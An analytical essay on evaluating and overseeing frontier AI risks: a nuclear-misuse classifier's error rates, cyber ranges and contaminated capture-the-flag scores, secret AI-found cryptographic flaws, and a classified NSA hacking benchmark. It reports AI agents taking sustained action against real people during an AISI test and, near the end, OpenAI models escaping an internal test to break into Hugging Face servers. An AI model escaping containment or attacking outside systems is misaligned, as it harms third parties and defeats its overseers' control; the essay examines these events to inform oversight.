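A false-flag rate of 3.5% would be far too high for a tool that monitors a popular chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 concerning ones. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the concerning ones. If it also flagged even 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive about 1,000 false flags, and only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. If it flagged 0.01%, there would be 10 false flags, and about half of all flags would be correct.

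A test on 85 harmless conversations can't reliably distinguish a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of such conversations from one that wrongly flags fewer than 0.01%. The first classifier would still have a 43% chance of making no mistakes (0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error.

Missed conversations let possible misuse go unnoticed. They are easy to confuse with false alarms, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2% that the classifier missed as harmless conversations it had labelled harmful. How much the misses matter depends on whether they are random. If they are, a person who has three concerning conversations has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of escaping notice every time (0.052³ ≈ 0.00014), provided Anthropic monitors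 all three. But if the classifier misses a type of conversation because the indicators don't cover it, it will keep missing them however many a person has.

The repeated testing and refinement is another reason for caution. A program that developers adjust until it does well on a set of prompts will do better on those prompts than on new ones. Anthropic called the results preliminary, and its post doesn't mention any prompts kept aside for a final test. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it.

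### What happened with real conversations

When Anthropic announced the project, it was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The classifier's earlier record on harmless prompts was perfect, but during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless.

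Anthropic concluded from this that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts don't capture, and that several tools work better together than one. Both conclusions are reasonable. But the company had also written that the test suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, and its own experience shows that this claim was too strong.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This blind test is better evidence than a demonstration. But the prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether the classifier missed any.

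A company that monitors live traffic learns much more about its classifier's false flags than about its misses. Staff can read each flagged conversation and decide whether it was harmless. To count the misses, they would have to search the unflagged conversations, nearly all of which are innocent. Users also have good reason to object to someone reading those conversations. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it has not given a detection rate for that traffic.

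### The classifier and the model

The 94.8% figure describes the classifier, not Claude. A classifier could recognise every concerning question whether the model being asked knew nothing useful about weapons or knew a great deal. The risk in those two cases is very different, and only a test of the model can show which case applies.

| Activity | What it examines | Who supplies the ground truth | Published result |
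| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming on a secure system | Whether Claude gives dangerous nuclear help | NNSA staff | None |
| Test on synthetic prompts | Whether the classifier labels conversations correctly | NNSA staff, who confirm the labels | 94.8% detected, no false flags |
| Monitoring of Claude's traffic | The same, with real users | Anthropic's reviewers and tools | Examples, but no rates |

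NNSA tested Claude for a year and then helped to build a classifier as a safeguard. The classifier's existence is very weak evidence about what Claude knows. The testers may have found something that worried them, but they may equally have found nothing and wanted a safeguard in place before more capable models arrived. Anthropic had good reasons to want the classifier in either case.

### Objections to the project

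*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that discussion of AI and security has concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this has crowded out a more urgent conversation about AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and for choosing targets. The paper came out before Anthropic announced the classifier, and it objects to the priorities behind such projects. The dispute that put the partnership in doubt in 2026 was over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than the use of Claude to build a nuclear weapon, which gives the objection some support.

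An early Claude model may not have contained any nuclear secrets. If so, a reassuring result from NNSA's red-teaming would reflect that gap, and would be weak evidence that the testers' questions were thorough enough to expose a model that did contain some. A list of indicators based on those sessions might also miss the kinds of help that only a later model could give.

This seems right, but it is a reason to repeat the tests rather than abandon them. A finding that a model lacks secret knowledge is useful, but it goes out of date quickly. The two models that Axios named, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both date from 2024, and current models can do scientific reasoning that was well beyond them.

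Anthropic and NNSA have mostly defended the project by pointing to the government's expertise. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the government has unique expertise in evaluating certain national security risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called testing for nuclear and radiological risks a "national security imperative". These are good reasons for NNSA to do the testing, but they don't help an outsider judge how well NNSA has done it.

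The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a January 2026 update based on workshops with nuclear security experts, identifies access to nuclear material as the main obstacle for an attacker, ahead of hazardous knowledge. This is close to OpenAI's argument, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report set nuclear weapons aside for a similar reason. If the Forum is right, a classifier that detects conversations about weapons development restricts access to hazardous knowledge, which is the less important obstacle. The Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on what AI models can do.

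The experts at the workshops proposed avoiding the problem of classified information by studying theft of material and sabotage of facilities instead of weapons design. This helps only partly. According to the same update, much of the information about how facilities protect themselves is also sensitive or classified, and without it developers have trouble designing tests or deciding what level of risk is too high.

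### Whether other companies adopted the classifier

Anthropic hoped the project would be a blueprint for other developers. It promised to share its approach through the Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum's January update doesn't report that any had done so. It lists classifiers among several possible safeguards, along with removing information from models and limiting what is made public, and describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed.

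Companies may have adopted the classifier without announcing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says the group publishes material on this subject only after expert review, because of the information and attention hazards. This policy is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether companies are using a safeguard without announcing it or never adopted it.

A competitor might also hesitate for practical reasons. Each company's users ask different questions, so the competitor would need to test the classifier on its own traffic. It would also want NNSA to confirm the labels for any new test prompts, and the agency has a limited number of people who can do that.

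### The dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute unrelated to nuclear misuse threatened the partnership in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it wanted assurances about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. The Pentagon separately named Anthropic a supply chain risk.

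An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement leaves open whether a safety test counts as a use. NNSA could argue that it examines Claude as a possible threat and does not depend on it as a tool. But the President's order, read literally, required agencies to stop both testing Claude and using it as a tool.

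The supply chain designation mainly concerns defence work, but it also affected other security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June. By early September, about when the six months ran out, the Commerce Secretary was suggesting that the company and the President were "in tune", while a senior Pentagon official insisted that the designation still stood (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

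The courts have not settled the matter either. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic illegally. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different rule. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing national security work, though neither case was about NNSA's tests.

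NNSA's latest known public comment on the subject was in March, so it is unclear whether its staff still test Claude. If they have stopped, Anthropic can't replace them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was recruiting analysts in July to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts can improve the company's policies and safeguards, but they would need permission to use the government's secrets.

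Part of the difficulty is that the government has two interests in the same models. When the 2024 memorandum came out, the head of NNSA said in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that the government had a responsibility both to evaluate AI's effects and to harness AI for nuclear missions. A disagreement between the government as customer and an AI developer as supplier can therefore interrupt a safety test, even if both want the test to continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, treats the dispute as a lesson for everyone working on AI and nuclear weapons. Its policy options include regular channels for sharing information between the government, AI developers and the national laboratories.

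The government now has computing facilities that could support this kind of testing. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon, that can hold Restricted Data up to the Secret level. NNSA described the system as part of a general modernisation of its computing. The agency could say which models it has tested, and when, without revealing what it found.

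## Cyber: answers that can be checked by running them

Cyber is the easiest of the five fields to test, because an evaluator can build a harmless practice target and have a computer check whether an attack worked. The evaluator sets up software or a small network, separates it from the internet, and gives the model a goal, such as reading a file that only a successful intruder could reach. If the model reports the file's contents correctly, it has got in. Checking this doesn't require an expert or a security clearance, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the model did it.

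Unlike the grading of nuclear answers, this check works even when a model uses an unpublished flaw, because it depends on what happened to the machine rather than on an answer key. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of practice networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes software that collects evidence from each run to verify success. Models working on these networks also found vulnerabilities outside the benchmark.

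Practice targets in cyber can also be very similar to real ones. A biologist has to replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one, but a cyber evaluator can install the same program that a bank or hospital uses. Attacking your own computers is legal, and a run takes hours, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks. Keeping the target isolated requires care, though. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute then paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls.

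Governments can publish some of what they find, too. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares models' success rates on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete working attack. NNSA has published no comparable figure for what Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

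### Capture-the-flag exercises and online solutions

In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants look for a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. People compete in these exercises, which are also convenient for testing AI because a flag is either right or wrong.

In February 2025, OpenAI gave its deep research model more than 100 public exercises, which an in-house expert had sorted into high school, college and professional levels. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Without web access, the model solved 82% of the high school exercises, 55% of the college ones and 47% of the professional ones. With web access, it solved 92%, 91% and 70%.

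People had posted solutions to many of these exercises online, so the model's much better results with web access did not necessarily show that it had become a better hacker. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a posted solution. The company removed those runs and recalculated the scores, this time for single attempts.

| Level | All runs with web access | Without runs that found hints online | Share of the score that disappeared |
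| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 6% |
| College | 56.8% | 39.0% | 31% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 40% |

The remaining scores were within the margin of error of the scores without web access, so OpenAI attributed the apparent gain mainly to contamination.

The size of the drop roughly indicates how common the problem was. If every removed run had succeeded, those runs made up about 29% of college-level runs (0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 39% ≈ 57%) and about 14% of professional-level runs. If some of them failed despite the hints, the shares were higher.

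The automatic check could not detect any of this, because it confirms only that the model has the flag, not that the model broke into anything to get it. Somebody has to read the record of the run to see how the model got the flag, and the cases are not always clear. OpenAI describes models that found part of a solution without looking for one, and others that searched for a solution but found a write-up of a different exercise, which OpenAI doesn't count as contamination. Removing every run with a hint may also overcorrect, since the model might have solved some of those exercises without it.

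So openness makes cyber tests easy to build and mark, but it also makes them easy to spoil. The lower scores are the better measure of how the model would do against a system with an unfamiliar flaw. They may understate the danger to an organisation that hasn't fixed an old one, because a real attacker is free to look up published advice. (A flag copied from a website, on the other hand, is useless outside the exercise.)

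Whether a model is scored on one attempt or twelve also matters, because an attacker, like an evaluator, can often see whether an attempt has worked and keep trying if it hasn't. A novice with twelve suggestions for rescuing a cell culture has no similarly quick way to find the right one. But repetition helps less than it would if every exercise were equally hard. If the model had an independent 17.7% chance of solving each professional exercise on every attempt, it would solve about 90% of them within 12 attempts (1 − 0.823¹² ≈ 0.90). It actually solved 47% without web access, so it must have solved some exercises fairly often and had almost no chance on others.

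### Tests that models have outgrown

OpenAI's scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every then-current frontier model had fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "useless". The company sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but AISI's results are consistent with it.

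Evaluators responded by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines, services and weaknesses. A model has to link many steps to reach its goal. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and around 20 machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for this range and a second one, "Cooling Tower". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives results for a harder range, "Zero Energy", and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

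| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The earlier GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

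Such sudden jumps happen partly because a long chain of steps magnifies small improvements. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes the chain only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a range can look almost impossible for one model and fairly easy for a slightly more reliable successor.

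Zero Energy is also the best example so far of marking a test without knowing the answer. AISI planted no route through the network, so it had no model solution to compare with. The two OpenAI models found their own ways in, and AISI could still tell that they had succeeded.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of it succeeding every time would be less than 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But a perfect score can't show how much harder a network would have to be before the model failed. AISI also can't use success rates on this range to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

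AISI has had trouble keeping up with models' cyber capabilities. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate (2^(12/8)) and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate, though AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump. New tests are coming, including a classified US benchmark under Executive Order 14409, but at such rates models may already be able to solve a cyber range that took an evaluator a year to build.

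### What practice networks leave out

AISI's first two ranges were small, undefended networks in which the attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the model's cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure what the model can do, but it means the result doesn't apply directly to the public version.

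Live defences are hard to reproduce because organisations keep them private. A company that published how it detects intruders would help them avoid detection. Yet the chance of detection could matter more than anything measured on a cyber range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each of an attack's 32 steps and can stop the attack once they notice it. Only about 3% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. If the chance were 1% per step, about 72% would. An outside evaluator has little basis for judging which detection rate is closer to a typical company's.

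The state of real networks is private for the same reason. Few organisations would tell outsiders which of their machines run outdated software, and many probably don't have a complete list themselves. OpenAI notes that participants in an exercise know that a vulnerability exists and usually get a hint about how to start. An attacker on a real network has to work out which of many apparent weaknesses matter. Slater told Axios in July 2026 that testers were still a long way from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. The Zero Energy results have since narrowed that gap but not closed it.

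Attackers also keep their tools secret, which makes uplift harder to estimate than capability. All the ranges described here test a model working alone, with no comparison group of people who lack it. The missing comparison matters little for novices, who would presumably get nowhere on Zero Energy by themselves, so nearly all of the model's success would count as uplift. Novices in the biology trials often failed to use the models' knowledge, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help, and Thesis9 puts its fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. For an experienced criminal group or an intelligence agency, the baseline is what its private tools can already do. The model might add almost nothing, or it might let the group attack a hundred networks in the time it now needs for one.

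Before these questions were settled, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had advised AISI on its harder ranges, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reports. This seems sensible, since an organisation may lose much more money by strengthening its defences too late than by doing so too early.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

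In nuclear weapons work, a government knows things that AI developers don't. In December 2026, nearly the reverse was true in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and other data secret. Two AI developers had learned something almost nobody else knew and had told the US government.

The first statement came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

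Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that these were the discoveries their researchers had made while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name an algorithm, describe the methods or give exact dates. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

The companies also said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and don't immediately threaten the public. But they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A rushed migration is expensive, so this decision is better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than their wording is.

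Anthropic and OpenAI defend testing models in this way by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They add that cryptographers come to trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. But that trust depends on many people making those attempts and publishing what they find, and here the most important report is secret.

### What Britain's cyber agency confirmed

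The NCSC supplied the main outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that there had been a new and valid discovery concerning algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it was separate from research Anthropic had published a few days earlier, which described a theoretical attack on the newer standards.

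Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms or to say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which it asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

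This confirmation is valuable because the NCSC is a specialist agency with no product to sell, and it makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood their results. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had established that it was valid. There are two government assessments if British cryptographers reproduced the result, but perhaps only one if they relied on an American assessment.

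The US standards agency was less helpful. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, takes those results to mean Anthropic's published research. If so, NIST has not said whether it examined the secret findings.

### What outsiders cannot check

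Outsiders don't know which algorithms are affected or how badly. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out. As an invented example, suppose the best attack on an algorithm should take 2¹²⁸ steps and a model finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Such a weakness would be a serious scientific result and a good reason to change algorithms, but it would not let anyone read a stranger's messages. The public statements are consistent with either this kind of weakness or a more practical one that only a well-funded state could exploit.

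In principle, cryptography has the same advantage as other cyber tests, because someone with a practical attack can demonstrate it without explaining it, by decrypting a message that a sceptic has chosen. But the demonstration would reveal which algorithm is vulnerable, and an attack that takes 40,000 years could not be demonstrated this way. The companies have given no public demonstration, so people outside the small group with access have to rely on its members' word.

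Although the algorithm is secret, people have guessed at what it affects. According to Soghoian, one respected cryptographic engineer looked at which methods the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery affects a widely used family of algorithms. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. These guesses may be wrong, but the advice on what to replace gives capable researchers a hint about where to look.

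For an evaluator of misuse risk, the most important unknown is how much of the work the models did, which the statement doesn't say. If a model found the weaknesses almost unaided, anyone with a similar model might repeat the discovery, and the uplift for a hostile group would be enormous. If the model needed months of guidance from leading cryptographers, the group would need rare experts as well. Outsiders also can't tell whether models already on sale could find the weaknesses, though both companies say they are increasing the safeguards on their commercial and internal models.

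It is also unclear who else knew about the weaknesses. The companies say they have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, had found them earlier. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If a state had been using such a weakness for years, the models would be spreading an existing ability, which is a different risk from creating a new one.

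Outsiders may soon be able to check even less. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who say the NSA is considering new rules for AI companies. Staff doing sensitive cryptographic work would need security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The same people say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

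OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in this area. The case for control is that a practical attack on common encryption could do great damage before organisations had time to replace it. The case against is that the algorithms are public, so foreign laboratories can study them with their own models while American researchers wait for permission. Anthropic and OpenAI note that other countries have laboratories too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A clearance rule would also stop a company from freely choosing who tests its models' cryptographic abilities, even though every algorithm in the test was public. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs,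 and eventually failed.

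## The classified US benchmark for AI cyber capabilities

In Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to develop a classified benchmark for how well AI models can hack. NNSA keeps its nuclear tests of AI models secret because the correct answers are classified. Much of cybersecurity is public, and evaluators can build realistic tests from public software and publish the results, so the secrecy of the cyber benchmark is largely the government's choice.

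The order, signed on 2 June 2026, also gives the NSA the decisive role in the new benchmark, with the Commerce Department only consulting. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned the department to lead unclassified tests of cyber risk.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3(a) of the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model scored.

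The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Literally, the phrase refers to the threshold. Critics of the order generally assume that the director also decides whether each model has crossed it. Senator Ted Budd, in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), took the director's power to be deciding when to share assessments. The critics' reading seems the most practical, since somebody has to decide about each model and the order names nobody else.

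Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes these partners to be organisations such as critical infrastructure companies. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. Several news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

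Breaking Defense reported that developers can opt out of the later steps but not of the NSA's assessment. It quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers can't opt out once a model is on sale, because the NSA can test it like any other customer. But the agency can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director said it wants access to "all" models, which suggests that it did not have that access in August.

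Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. But section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers against Anthropic. According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit Protect Democracy, this led to a worldwide suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

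OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group on 26 June, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. They give a developer good reason to think refusing would be risky, but they are weaker evidence about the benchmark because both happened more than a month before officials had to finish it.

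### What became public

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe its contents, and added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official did not say whether the benchmark was also finished.

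The next day, officials went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covered only closed-weight models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did.

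The companies could not photograph or scan the document, so they have had to rely on memory. In September, one source told Axios that the government in effect expects developers to know when they have made a frontier model (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). If that is accurate, the companies still did not know the threshold a month after the framework was finished, and officials may not have been using one yet.

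Companies that were not at the meeting know even less. Semafor reported industry concern that these companies might not volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Tom Chavez, an investor who gave a sworn statement for Protect Democracy, said that in more than 25 years he had never had to make decisions about a sector whose federal rules outsiders could not read.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The White House science office then released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework's text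 and the names of the trusted partners.

The main reply came on 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government had reached an agreement with the group only the month before. The reply included an index of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out its contents.

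| Records | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another law, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and internal deliberation.

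The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists, so developers apparently propose customers and officials clear them. The index lists 28 messages over twelve weeks, an average of one every three days. It describes them as being about access to "a covered model", although the earliest is dated five weeks before the framework. The NSA may have had a threshold by late June, officials may have been calling models "covered" without one, or whoever wrote the index in October may have applied the term to earlier messages.

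### Whether the framework is classified

The claim to Exemption 1 conflicts with what officials said in August. That exemption applies only to records the government has properly classified. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House official described the framework as unclassified. Protect Democracy relied on both facts when it told the court that it was not seeking classified information and did not want the benchmarks or thresholds. The October reply still said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

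Officials may have classified the document after the August meetings. US rules allow this under certain conditions, even after somebody has requested the record. Alternatively, a few passages may have been classified all along, perhaps because they describe the threshold, and the official was being imprecise. This second explanation fits poorly with the government's position that it can't separate out and release any part of the seven pages. It would also mean that everyone who saw the full document on 4 August needed a security clearance, which seems unlikely for such a varied group of companies. The public evidence suggests that the framework was probably unclassified when the companies saw it, but nobody outside the government knows what has changed since.

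The lawsuit might not settle whether the framework was properly classified, because the government also cites Exemptions 3 and 5, and a judge could let it withhold the framework under either one without deciding that question. Exemption 5 looks weak here, since it mainly protects internal discussion and the framework was a finished document that officials had shown to outsiders. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no news outlet appears to have reported one since.

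### Reasons for a secret test

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified, but some reasons are fairly obvious. Developers can't train a model on a test they have never seen, and the model can't look up the answers the way OpenAI's deep research model did in public hacking exercises. A company that doesn't know the threshold also can't adjust a model to score just below it.

These are good reasons to keep a test private, but they don't require classification. OpenAI and SecureBio keep biology questions private without requiring security clearances. Classification makes more sense if the benchmark contains things that only the government knows and that would help attackers, such as unpublished software flaws or the defences of military networks. A foreign government might even use the threshold to estimate how strong an attack the NSA believes American networks can withstand.

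Secret information could also improve the test. The NSA helps defend real networks and studies the tools of foreign intelligence services. It could therefore add the live defences that AISI's practice networks lack, and compare a model's abilities with what skilled attackers can already do. Whether the benchmark does either is secret.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the benchmark for a different reason. It argues that a government test that can measure when a model has become dangerous is a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order on AI. This may well be right if the test works, but the public has to rely on the government's claim that it does.

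None of these reasons applies well to the framework. Reading the confidentiality terms or the rules about who may log in wouldn't help a developer cheat on a hacking test. The argument for withholding the trusted partners' names is better, because thieves would know where to look for a powerful hacking model if they had a list of the companies with early access to it.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

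Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, and evaluators of cyber capabilities do make them. A setup error in AISI's hardest practice network gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, but outsiders knew about the error and could take it into account. A similar error in the NSA's test could push a harmless model over the threshold, and an error in the other direction could keep a dangerous one below it. NSA staff may find such errors, but nobody else is well placed to look for them.

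*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The director must consult other officials, who could object to a decision, but they all belong to the same administration. The NSA also has an incentive to designate models, because that is how the government gets early access to them. This is a reason to want a second opinion on the agency's decisions, though it doesn't mean the agency will abuse its power.

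A secret test can also become obsolete without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders could see when the public cyber benchmarks had become too easy for models. The order requires agencies to "maintain" the classified benchmark, but only people with access can tell whether they are keeping it up to date.

Protect Democracy cites a recent example of what openness can achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report. On the same day, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators trying to prevent a repeat can't know whether the government's review checks for the same failure.

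The example supports publishing the framework more than publishing the benchmark, because releasing the benchmark's tasks would spoil a future test, while a report on a past incident doesn't. The government could still disclose what kinds of failure it tests for without releasing any of the tasks.

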